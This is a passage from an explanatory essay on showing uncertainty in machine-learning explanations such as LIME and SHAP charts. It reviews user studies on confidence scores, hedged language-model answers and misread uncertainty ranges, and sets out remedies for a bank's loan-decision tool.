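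The bank would have to run these checks with the same instructions it uses for real applications. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself can change the decision, and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit a model's explanations of its own answers. If the bank normally asks only for a recommendation, and requests reasons only when an applicant complains, a test that asks for both together may produce a different decision.

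Even a thorough check can't establish that an explanation is complete. The officer in the example found that age mattered because she thought to change it. If the decision had instead depended on the applicant's postcode or the phrasing of her cover letter, all of the officer's tests could have left it unchanged, and the officer would have known only that the stated reason was wrong.

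## Experiments that showed uncertainty to users

The case for telling users how uncertain an explanation is depends on four claims: people over-trust explanations, researchers can measure how uncertain an explanation is, users will understand this uncertainty when they see it, and they will then rely less on bad explanations but no less on good ones.

The evidence so far supports the first claim under some conditions and the second for some kinds of uncertainty. The third and fourth are about what people do with the information. Suppose the loan officer's chart shows a narrow range around the applicant's balance and a wide one around her income. If both claims are true, the officer will still believe that the low balance counted against the applicant, but will no longer be sure about the income. Disclosure fails if the officer ignores the ranges or decides that the whole chart is worthless.

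Slack and colleagues, who developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, cite experiments in which people too readily accepted inaccurate explanations. They left it to later research to test whether uncertainty intervals would help.

Even a user who responds perfectly to an interval can reject only the bad explanations that the interval identifies, and some of the worst explanations are not among them. For example, a sampling interval would not have warned the legal experts about the explanation that left out race and gender, because the omission was not random.

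### Ranges on the bars of a wine rating

Very few researchers have shown people the uncertainty of the explanation itself. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) did so in *Show or Suppress?*, where people on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a quality inspector who accepts a wine if it deserves more than 50 points out of 100. A model estimated each wine's score from five chemical measurements. Two of these, alcohol and vinegar taint, were imprecise, so the uncertainty came from noisy inputs rather than from random draws or the training data.

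There were five displays:

- The first showed the model's score without an explanation.
- The plain chart added a bar for each measurement, with the number of points it contributed.
- The chart with uncertainty also gave each bar a plus-or-minus figure.
- The adjusted chart moved weight away from the imprecise measurements and onto the others.
- The last display was the adjusted chart with plus-or-minus figures for the uncertainty that remained.

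The researchers used numbers because many people in a pilot study struggled to read violin plots, which draw the range around a bar as a curve. All five displays also showed the uncertainty of the measurements and of the final score. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding the bars' uncertainty to a screen that already showed two other kinds.

The adjusted chart needs some explanation of its own. Like LIME, the program fits a simple formula to the model's scores for similar wines, but it also penalizes the formula for giving weight to an imprecise input. It looks for the weights that minimize this sum:

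misfit to the model's scores + λ × sum of (uncertainty of each input × its weight)²

The larger λ is, the more the bars for imprecise inputs shrink. One wine in the paper changed as follows.

| Measurement | Uncertainty | Plain bar | Adjusted bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | ±1.0% | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | ±0.2 g/L | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | None | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | None | +0.5 | +0.7 |
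| Sulphur dioxide | None | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The bars add up to about the same total, +2.3 before and +2.6 after. But the model is unchanged and depends on alcohol as much as before. Wang and colleagues argue that the adjusted formula can stay closer to the model's score when a measurement varies, and their simulations support this for wines that the plain explanation fitted poorly. They also acknowledge that users may wrongly conclude that some inputs hardly matter. To limit this, they explained the adjustment to participants and let them bring back the original bars by hovering over the chart.

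Each participant judged 15 wines with one display and 15 with another. The analysis covers 131 people, about 52 of whom saw each display. The trust score is how strongly they agreed that they trusted the system's estimates, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

| Display | Correct decisions out of 15 | Seconds per wine | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chart | 12.6 | 15.3 | 1.35 |
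| Chart with uncertainty | 12.0 | 18.3 | Not significantly different |
| Adjusted chart | 13.9 | Not significantly different | 1.92 |
| Adjusted chart with uncertainty | 13.6 | Not significantly different | 1.87 |

Adding uncertainty to the plain chart made people take three seconds longer per wine, an increase of about 20%. It did not significantly change their trust, confidence or number of correct decisions. Wang and colleagues had predicted that it would lower trust. Adjusting the chart raised trust. When the adjusted chart had no plus-or-minus figures, people were also more confident and made significantly more correct decisions than with the plain chart.

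None of this shows whether disclosure reduces over-trust, because the model was right about all 15 wines. The researchers had picked only wines for which its score and the true score were on the same side of 50, so a decision was correct only if it followed the model. The share of correct decisions therefore measures how often people followed the model, which was 84% of the time with the plain chart, 80% with uncertainty and 93% with the adjusted chart.

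If the model had been wrong about some wines, people who followed it more often would probably have made more mistakes on those. The slight drop when uncertainty was shown, which looks like a disadvantage here, might then have been a benefit. The higher trust also doesn't show that people's trust was better placed, because the display they trusted more understated how much the model used two doubtful measurements. Its total score also had a narrower range than the original, so people may have followed it simply because it looked more definite.

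Wang and colleagues kept the model accurate because people need feedback over many trials to learn when to distrust a system. They expect the adjusted chart with uncertainty would also lead people to trust wrong predictions.

The study found no significant effect from showing uncertainty, but it could have missed a moderate one. Each display had about 52 participants, and to allow for many comparisons, the researchers called a difference significant only if its p-value was below .001. The average may also hide differences between people. When the chart showed uncertainty, participants who said they tolerate uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the model's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This analysis was exploratory and relied on a few general personality questions, but it suggests that the same range can reassure some officers and put off others.

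The paper mainly recommends showing the uncertainty of the bars once the adjustment has made it small, because large uncertainty slows and worries users. This is reasonable if the goal is to get users to trust a good system, but it is backwards for reducing overconfidence, because the loan officer most needs to see the range when it is wide.

### Choosing explanations by their uncertainty

The paper that introduced BayesLIME includes a user study, but its participants did not see uncertainty intervals. Slack and colleagues hid the parts of handwritten digit images that an explanation marked as most important, then asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to identify the digits. If those parts were the most important, the digits should be hard to recognize.

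For each of 15 images, the researchers produced several explanations with different numbers of draws. They compared the explanation that best matched the model according to BayesLIME's error uncertainty with the LIME explanation that had the best ordinary measure of fit. People misidentified 30.7% of the digits with the explanations selected using BayesLIME and 25.7% with the LIME explanations.

The difference supports the second claim in the case for disclosure, that measured uncertainty can help tell better explanations from worse ones. It doesn't show whether users understand an interval or act on it. The support for the claim is also incomplete, because the test measured which parts of a digit people need to recognize it, and a model might recognize a 4 by something else.

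The study does suggest a way to use uncertainty that requires nothing from the user. A bank's program could check the ranges and keep drawing samples until they were narrow enough, or leave a bar off the chart if its direction remained unclear. This would address only the uncertainty the program had measured, and a tidy chart might make the officer more confident than is justified.

### A confidence score beside the answer

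Researchers have studied uncertainty about a model's answer (predictive uncertainty) much more than uncertainty about its explanation. These experiments show whether people can use a number to decide when to be careful, but they can't show how people respond to a range around a bar in an explanation chart.

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. They gained five cents for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half saw the model's confidence score for each case.

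Without confidence scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, so they couldn't tell by themselves which predictions were reliable. With the scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often than people without scores. The scores mainly helped people see when to trust the model more, which is useful but doesn't by itself fix over-trust.

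Confidence scores also didn't make people's final answers more accurate. This is weaker evidence against showing uncertainty than it seems, because people did worse than the model at every level of confidence. The model was right about 75% of the time and people about 65%. Even a perfect response to the scores could not have beaten accepting every prediction. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few wrong answers to correct.

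In a second experiment, nine people saw SHAP charts instead of confidence scores. The researchers hoped the chart would serve as a warning, since the evidence in a doubtful case might look mixed, with no bar standing out. But participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much like people who had seen neither a chart nor a score. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and no group saw both a chart and a score.

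Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, did combine them. Their participants also predicted incomes, with a threshold of $100,000 to allow for inflation since the data's collection in 1994. The methods section gives 112 participants, though the abstract gives 120. Each person practised on 12 cases with feedback and then judged 16 more, giving an answer before and after seeing the model's. There were four displays, each of which added something to the one before:

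- The first showed only the prediction.
- The second added the model's confidence in that prediction.
- The third added the model's recall, which is the share of high earners, and of low earners, that it correctly identifies.
- The fourth added SHAP charts of the individual prediction and of the whole model.

With every display except the first, people's final answers were significantly more accurate than the model's, which were right 75% of the time. Explanations didn't raise accuracy further. The gains came mostly when a participant was unsure and the model was confident, which is when following the model makes the most sense.

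People also rated how much they had relied on the model for each case. With the second display, their ratings were 19% higher when the model was confident than when it wasn't. With the third and fourth displays, which also showed the confidence score, the ratings hardly changed. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who saw only the confidence score had nothing else to judge the model by. Another possibility is that the score lost its effect because people had more to read. But people were rating how much they felt they had relied on the model, and they may have followed the score more than they realized.

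When both the participant and the model were confident, people's accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's answer, and the drop was statistically significant only when they were also shown explanations. Papantonis and Belle interpret this as slight over-reliance. If they are right, two kinds of information about the model's reliability did not prevent it. But each group had about 28 people, who judged only four such cases each, and this was one of many comparisons. No group saw explanations without uncertainty scores, so the experiment can't show whether the over-reliance would have been worse without the scores.

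The recall figures show how easily a statistic can mislead. The paper explains their value by describing a model that is 80% confident in a prediction when its predictions for that class are correct only half the time. But recall doesn't measure how often predictions for a class are correct. A model that labelled everyone a high earner would have a recall of 100% for high earners and be wrong about most people. Since specialists can confuse the two measures, a loan officer probably will too.

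Experts don't always act on uncertainty scores either. In a 2026 study, five medical experts accepted 12 of 30 wrong predictions even though the system displayed uncertainty scores. With so few people and cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to well over half.

### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

A language model can put its uncertainty into words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any sources they liked, and most also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. Half of its answers were wrong.

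One group saw answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The last group had no AI.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This may be because impersonal hedges can sound like remarks about medicine, whereas first-person hedges clearly express the system's doubt about its answer.

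This is the best evidence that disclosure can reduce overreliance. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so people could not have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones. If people had merely rejected more answers overall, they would have lost as many right answers as they avoided wrong ones, and their accuracy would not have changed. The hedges presumably prompted them to think again or look elsewhere, and that helped them find the errors. The loan officer has no search engine that can tell her whether an applicant will repay, so she might gain less from the same prompt.

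The effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory. In the chat records that Biswas and Lin analysed, users checked only 10% more often after an answer with words of doubt.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied informative hedges. They compared how likely people thought a language model's answers were to be correct with the model's internal confidence in those answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

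The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer sounded doubtful. People's confidence in the answers moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This directly tests algorithmic overconfidence about answers, but a reader who correctly learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know whether the reason given for it is the real one.

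### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All of this assumes that the number or phrase on the screen is accurate. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions with a score of 80% are correct. Zhang and colleagues found before their experiment that their models' scores matched the actual results very well, but they warn that many models' scores do not.

The more people rely on a confidence score, the more harm an inaccurate one can do. Suppose the loan officer judges 65 out of 100 difficult files correctly on her own. The system reports 90% confidence on these files but is right about only 60 of them. If she trusts the score and follows the system, she will make five more mistakes than she would have alone. An accurate score of 60% would have given her reason to rely on her own judgment.

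Language models are especially likely to cause this problem because their stated confidence is often too high. Kim and colleagues cite studies showing that the expressions of uncertainty models produce unprompted are also a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. The rewording that Steyvers and colleagues used depends on the model's internal confidence, so it can be no more reliable than that confidence.

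Some evidence suggests that confidence signals help more when they are accurate. Kim and colleagues summarize a study in which Radensky and colleagues varied how well a music recommender's stated confidence matched its performance. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people may still have relied on the system too little.

A range around a bar can be miscalibrated too. In simulations by Marx and colleagues, the 95% ranges from repeated retraining missed the true explanation about half the time. An officer who might question the precision of a plain bar may trust one with a narrow range marked 95%, even if the range is wrong. Before a bank shows ranges to its staff, it should test how often they contain the right value, at least on artificial data where that value is known.

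### Blanket distrust and extra effort

One worry is that people who see any sign of uncertainty will distrust everything the system tells them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lim and Dey in which showing high uncertainty lowered trust even when the system behaved correctly. Wang and colleagues found no significant drop in trust among their own participants, but those participants could already see that the final score was uncertain.

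How much harm such distrust does depends on how accurate the system is. If hedges made people accept wrong answers 15 percentage points less often and right answers 5 points less often, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions would change as follows.

| Answers that carry a hedge | Share of these that are right | Change in accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer from a poor system | 50% | +5 points |
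| Every answer from a good system | 90% | −3 points |
| Only the good system's doubtful answers | 60% | +3 points |

The figures are invented, but the first row is like the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which half of the answers were wrong. If a system is right 90% of the time, putting the same hedges on every answer would make people less accurate, because they would reject too many right answers. If it is right 75% of the time, the hedges would not change people's accuracy. The last row shows why a warning has to be selective. Adding the same disclaimer to every answer may reduce overreliance and still leave users worse off.

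The same applies to explanations. Ranges are useful to the officer when some are wide and others narrow, because she can then keep the balance as a reason and drop the income, which has the wider range. If every bar on every chart has a wide range, she can only trust all of them or none.

Another objection is that uncertainty takes effort to read. Wang and colleagues measured three extra seconds, which would add up to only two minutes for an officer with forty files. The extra time brought no improvement in their experiment, but the model there was always right, so careful thought couldn't help by exposing its mistakes. In a house valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues describe, a display of the system's uncertainty made people slow down and think analytically, as intended.

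Attention is probably scarcer than time. Adding a range to each of 20 inputs on a chart gives users 20 more things to read, and Papantonis and Belle's participants seemed to respond less to even a single confidence score when other information surrounded it. A range also doesn't make the decision easier to check, so according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, it would do little to help a tired officer.

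### Whether to show the explanation at all

If explanations mislead people and a simple confidence score helps them decide just as well, the easiest remedy might be to leave the explanation out. The experiments with beer reviews, innovation proposals and physicians judging skin diseases all suggest this.

A confidence score isn't a complete substitute, though. In the bee experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence agreed with slightly more of its wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction. Novices may trust a prediction more when the score is high, but have no alternative answer when it is low.

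Papantonis and Belle also found benefits that the number of correct decisions doesn't measure. In a test after the main task, people who had seen explanations were better at identifying the most important inputs, working out which change would alter a prediction, and predicting what the model would do. Papantonis and Belle cite Ashoori and Weisz, whose findings suggest that in high-stakes uses people may entirely dismiss a model that comes without explanations, however accurate it is.

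One compromise is to explain why the model is uncertain instead of why it reached its decision. The officer's screen might say that the model was trained on few applicants of this age with so little money in the bank. That gives her a reason to examine the file more closely instead of stopping at a list of reasons for refusal. Such a message would need the same testing as any other explanation, since it could also be plausible but false.

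The bank could leave the chart off the screen where the officer decides and still give it to the applicant, who wants to know what to change, and to an auditor, who wants to know what the model uses. Both act on the explanation itself, so an error in a bar matters more to them than to the officer. They have the most to gain from seeing each bar's range, but nearly all the participants in these experiments were in the officer's position.

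## How users can mistake one kind of uncertainty for another

Suppose the bank adds ranges to its charts that reflect only sampling uncertainty. Each range shows how far a bar could be from the value that unlimited random draws would give. It doesn't show whether the applicant would repay or how well the model predicts repayment. The loan officer may still take a narrow range to mean that the model is reliable, or a wide one to mean that the model is unsure about this applicant, when the program only needed to run for longer.

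The explanation of a worthless model can still have narrow uncertainty ranges. If a programmer accidentally shuffles the repayment records before training, the model learns nothing about who repays, but it still uses a fixed calculation to turn each applicant's details into a score. With enough draws, SHAP can estimate to within a tenth of a point how much the balance moved that score, and the chart will look as precise as one for a good model.

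### What each misreading costs

Say the officer judges 70 out of 100 files correctly on her own. The ranges are narrow on 60 files and wide on 40, for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. She follows the system when the ranges are narrow and her own judgment when they are wide.

| What the officer follows | Correct decisions if the system is right on 55 files | Correct decisions if the system is right on 90 files |
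|---|---|---|
| Her own judgment | 70 | 70 |
| The system | 55 | 90 |
| Whichever the range suggests | 61 | 82 |

With the poor system, narrow ranges led her to make nine fewer correct decisions than she would have made alone. She also made eight fewer correct decisions with the good system when its ranges were wide, because she overruled advice she should have taken. The bank could have prevented this second drop by running the program for longer.

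In practice, width and accuracy may not be completely unrelated. Slack and colleagues give a formula for the number of draws that BayesLIME needs to reach a chosen plus-or-minus margin at the 95% level:

total draws = 4 × misfit ÷ (average closeness × (margin ÷ 1.96)²)

Doubling the misfit between the model and its straight-line explanation doubles the number of draws needed to keep the range equally wide. If the program uses the same number of draws for everyone, the ranges will be widest where the model's scores bend or jump most. The model might also make more mistakes there, in which case a wide range would happen to give a weak warning of a mistake. But more draws would narrow the range and remove that warning without making the model better.

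### A warning from the researchers who built the ranges

Slack and colleagues worry most that users of their method could confuse low sampling uncertainty with low model uncertainty, and so trust inaccurate predictions even more. They don't discuss the opposite mistake of blaming the model for a wide range.

The concern is reasonable because the models in the paper's own tests were often wrong. A random forest that predicted whether defendants would be rearrested within two years was right on 62.5% of new cases. Another that classified German loan applicants as good or bad customers was right on 64%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good customers, so approving everyone would have been right more often. Yet with enough draws, the program could make the ranges for its explanations of either model as narrow as anyone wanted.

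Slack and colleagues also warn that their ranges do not protect against models that look fair only because they behave differently on invented cases. For such a model, drawing more invented cases only makes a false explanation more precise. The researchers suggest educating users and working with psychologists and designers to make possible errors more obvious.

Neither their user study nor the main wine experiment tested whether users actually confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

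### Twelve people and a wine chart

Before that experiment, Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from a university, 11 of them students. Each thought aloud while judging one or two wines with three of the displays in turn.

Most users understood the charts, and some found the ranges useful. One woman thought the ±1.9 beside a wine's score was "a random estimation of uncertainty" until she saw from the ranges on the bars where it came from.

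Another participant counted the same uncertainty twice. After seeing the ranges on the bars, this person gave a wider margin for the wine's score, thinking the bars were uncertain "apart from" the ±1.9. But the ±1.9 already included the bars' uncertainty. A few others also widened their margins.

The arithmetic makes this mistake easy. The bars add up to the total, but their margins don't, as one participant discovered on trying to add them. If the errors are independent, their squares add up. With invented margins of 1.5 and 1.2 for the two imprecise measurements:

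margin of the total = √(1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.9

Simple addition gives 2.7, and someone who then adds the 1.9 again ends up with 4.6.

The woman who now understood the ±1.9 also used a range to return to a score she already believed in. She had learned from a background table that low vinegar taint improves a wine, so she expected its bar to be positive. The chart showed −0.1, with a margin of 1.0. She decided that the bar could be positive and raised her estimate of the wine's score by one point, although the same margin would have justified lowering it by a point.

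*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports that counsellors who made assessments with an algorithm's help became relatively more confident when the explanation named causes they already considered strong. Uncertainty ranges could add to this effect, because a bar whose range includes zero can seem to support either opinion. In the wine interviews, participants chose the end of a range that suited them. Two used the lower end to be safe, while another raised a borderline wine's score because it "has a chance to be above 50".

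Two participants' remarks come closest to the misreadings Slack and colleagues had in mind, or to the reverse of them. One participant trusted the adjusted chart less when it included ranges, because they showed that "the machine has a certain discrepancy". The problem was in the measurements whether or not the chart showed it. The woman with the vinegar taint made the opposite mistake. She trusted the adjusted chart more because she thought the adjustment would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements, but it had only moved weight from some bars to others.

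Twelve interviews can't show how common these mistakes are. But the participants had completed a tutorial and could ask the researcher questions, and a loan officer may have neither advantage.

### Uncertainty about an average and the spread around it

Larger experiments have tested a similar confusion with charts of scientific results. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, but individual patients typically differ from the average by 15. With 10,000 patients in each group, a trial could estimate the average effect as between 4.6 and 5.4 points. A randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one only 59% of the time, but someone who sees only the narrow range might expect nearly every treated patient to do better than nearly every untreated one.

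*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared two kinds of uncertainty interval. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study has estimated an average. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes are likely to fall. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. In a second experiment, charts that showed only the precision of the average led people to underestimate how much individual outcomes varied.

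Even experts can mistake the uncertainty of an average for the spread of individual outcomes. In *An Illusion of Predictability in Scientific Results* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. They overestimated effects when they saw only the uncertainty of the average, and showing both made their judgments more accurate.

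This is the closest evidence for the narrow-range misreading, because readers mistake a range that shrinks with more data or computation for a measure of something that doesn't shrink. But the confusion may be weaker on a loan chart. The two ranges for a drug both describe blood pressure and fit on the same axis, whereas the range around the officer's bar is in points of the model's score and the model's reliability depends on who repays. The confusion could also be stronger, because doctors know that patients vary, while the officer may know very little about how the program drew the chart.

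In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology, six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups accepted more than three on average. One of the statements was that the true average had a 95% probability of lying within the interval. That reading is correct for the ranges from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, as long as their assumptions hold, so the study has less bearing on explanations than its title suggests. Still, it shows that researchers who use intervals in their work can misunderstand them, so a label such as "95% interval" is unlikely to be enough for a loan officer.

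### Ranges that more draws won't narrow

The officer can't learn one rule for reading all ranges, because explanation methods use the same marks to show different things. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) plots how much an input's contribution varies across random orders of the inputs. A wide spread for the balance, for example, means that its effect depends on which other inputs the program has already revealed, such as the applicant's income.

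This spread and a sampling range can look very different for the same bar. For the applicant whose balance lowered his score by an average of 12 points, individual draws were typically 20 points away from that average. With 769 draws, the 95% sampling range is about −13.4 to −10.6. If the draws follow a bell curve and vary only because of the order, the middle half of them runs from −25.5 to +1.5. More draws would narrow the sampling range but not the spread. An officer who saw the spread might ask for a rerun when she needs an explanation of how balance and income work together.

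For some models, a wide range does indicate doubt about the prediction. A Gaussian process, for example, calculates how uncertain each of its predictions is. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) includes this uncertainty in the bars, along with the uncertainty from estimating them, so that users can adjust their trust in the model. An officer who became more cautious because of these ranges would be reading them correctly. But the estimation methods work only for Gaussian processes, so most banks couldn't use them directly.

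| Where the range comes from | What a wide range means | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of random draws | The program stopped early | More draws |
| The order of the inputs | The input's effect depends on other inputs | An explanation that includes their joint effects |
| Imprecise measurements | The applicant's details may be wrong | Better measurements |
| A Gaussian process's predictive uncertainty | The model is unsure about this case | More data on similar cases |

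The bars in an explanation chart can themselves represent uncertainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) calculate how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. On a chart of these contributions, a long bar for the balance could mean that her balance made the prediction less certain, not that it lowered her score.

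### Counterfactuals with a range

A range in a counterfactual doesn't always indicate uncertainty. Suppose the bank tells the 32-year-old applicant that she would have got the loan with an income between £45,000 and £52,000. If the explanation is correct, any income in that range would have been enough, including £50,000, which a single figure of £45,000 would have left unclear. A wider range gives her more ways to succeed. If she reads it as a margin of error, she may think the bank doesn't know the exact requirement and wait until she earns £52,000 to be safe.

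In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested ranges like this with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP-based list of important inputs, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the model's predicted price by €50,000. The researchers fixed the width of the ranges at 10% of each input's full scale, so a narrow range didn't mean the model was more certain.

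The experiment had three parts:

- For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
- For another 20, they estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
- For a final 30, they chose whether to let the AI make the estimate or do it themselves. Half of these houses had three of their ten features hidden.

In the first part, people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations. In the last part, they chose the AI significantly more often, though not when features were hidden. The paper reports no significant differences between the three types of explanation, although it calls ranges clearly superior to the others.

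People who saw ranges relied on the AI more but were no better than the others at guessing its predictions. They may have mistaken the ranges for a sign of precision. But Röber and colleagues didn't report what people thought the ranges meant, so the ranges may simply have been more useful. The experiment also can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake, because the model's accuracy never varied. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, which suggests that choosing the AI was often sensible.

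### Three ways to prevent the confusion

A bank could remove the sampling range from the chart, separate it from other kinds of uncertainty, or replace it with a sentence. Researchers have tested some of these options more than others.

| Remedy | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Compute until sampling uncertainty is negligible, then leave it out | Technical tests without users |
| Show sampling uncertainty and the model's reliability separately, with labels | Experts read scientific charts more accurately when they saw both kinds of uncertainty |
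| Say what would change if the program ran again or the bank retrained the model | Experiments with hedged answers, which were about the answer rather than its explanation |

The first remedy is becoming cheaper. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, approximate the bank's model with a simpler one whose exact Shapley values a program can calculate. The program estimates the bars for both models from the same random draws. It knows how far off the simpler model's estimate is, so it can correct the real one:

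corrected bar = estimate − c × (simple model's estimate − simple model's exact value)

Suppose the estimate for the balance is −17, while the simple model's is −13 and should be −11. The draws have made the simple model's bar 2 points too low. With c set to 1, the corrected bar for the bank's model is −15. The program chooses c from the data, and at the best choice:

remaining variance = original variance × (1 − correlation²)

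If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of the variance remains, the same reduction as taking ten times as many draws. In tests on five datasets, Goldwasser and Hooker found that variance fell by up to 90%. The correction adds almost no computation when the method treats the inputs as independent, but it needs preparatory work when the method allows for correlations between them.

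*Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a method that stops the program once a new run would be unlikely to change the order of the top inputs. After about 1,540 draws per input, no more than one rerun in 40 should reverse the bars of 0.12 and 0.10, compared with about one in 12 after 769. If the program runs out of draws first, one version returns the message "Failed to verify". A loan officer could easily think this referred to the applicant's documents, so the bank should instead say that the program could not determine which input mattered more.

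Leaving out a negligible range prevents both misreadings, but a tidy chart may still make the officer overconfident. The bank would have to give her the model's track record separately.

The second remedy does this by showing the track record next to the chart. Labels alone may not prevent mistakes, because the wine display labeled the uncertainty of the measurements, the bars and the score separately, and at least one person still counted some of the uncertainty twice. One participant also thought that adding ranges to the adjusted chart gave "too much information". Putting the two quantities in different units may help, because the officer could hardly add "this bar is accurate to within 1 point" to "the model was right on 60 of the last 100 similar files".

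Some kinds of uncertainty can safely be combined in one range. The interval in *The Explanation Game* (2019) covers the uncertainty from trying a limited number of feature orders and from comparing the applicant to a limited number of other people. More sampling reduces both, so a user doesn't need to tell them apart. Combining sampling uncertainty with uncertainty from retraining the model is riskier, because a user who sees a wide range won't know whether more sampling would narrow it.

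The third remedy is to state the difference in words. For the applicant with the two close bars, the officer's screen might show: "If we ran this chart again, the balance would almost certainly still come first. If we retrained the model on other past loans, income might come first." The bank can base the first sentence on the test of a new run, but for the second it has to retrain its model, which takes far more work than extra draws.

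The wording also has to show what is in doubt, which may be why "I'm not sure" had a clearer effect on medical answers than "there is uncertainty". The bank should not present the retraining result as a probability, since retrained models can all make the same mistake. A statement like "income came first in 7 of 20 retrained models" is safer because it reports only what the bank observed.
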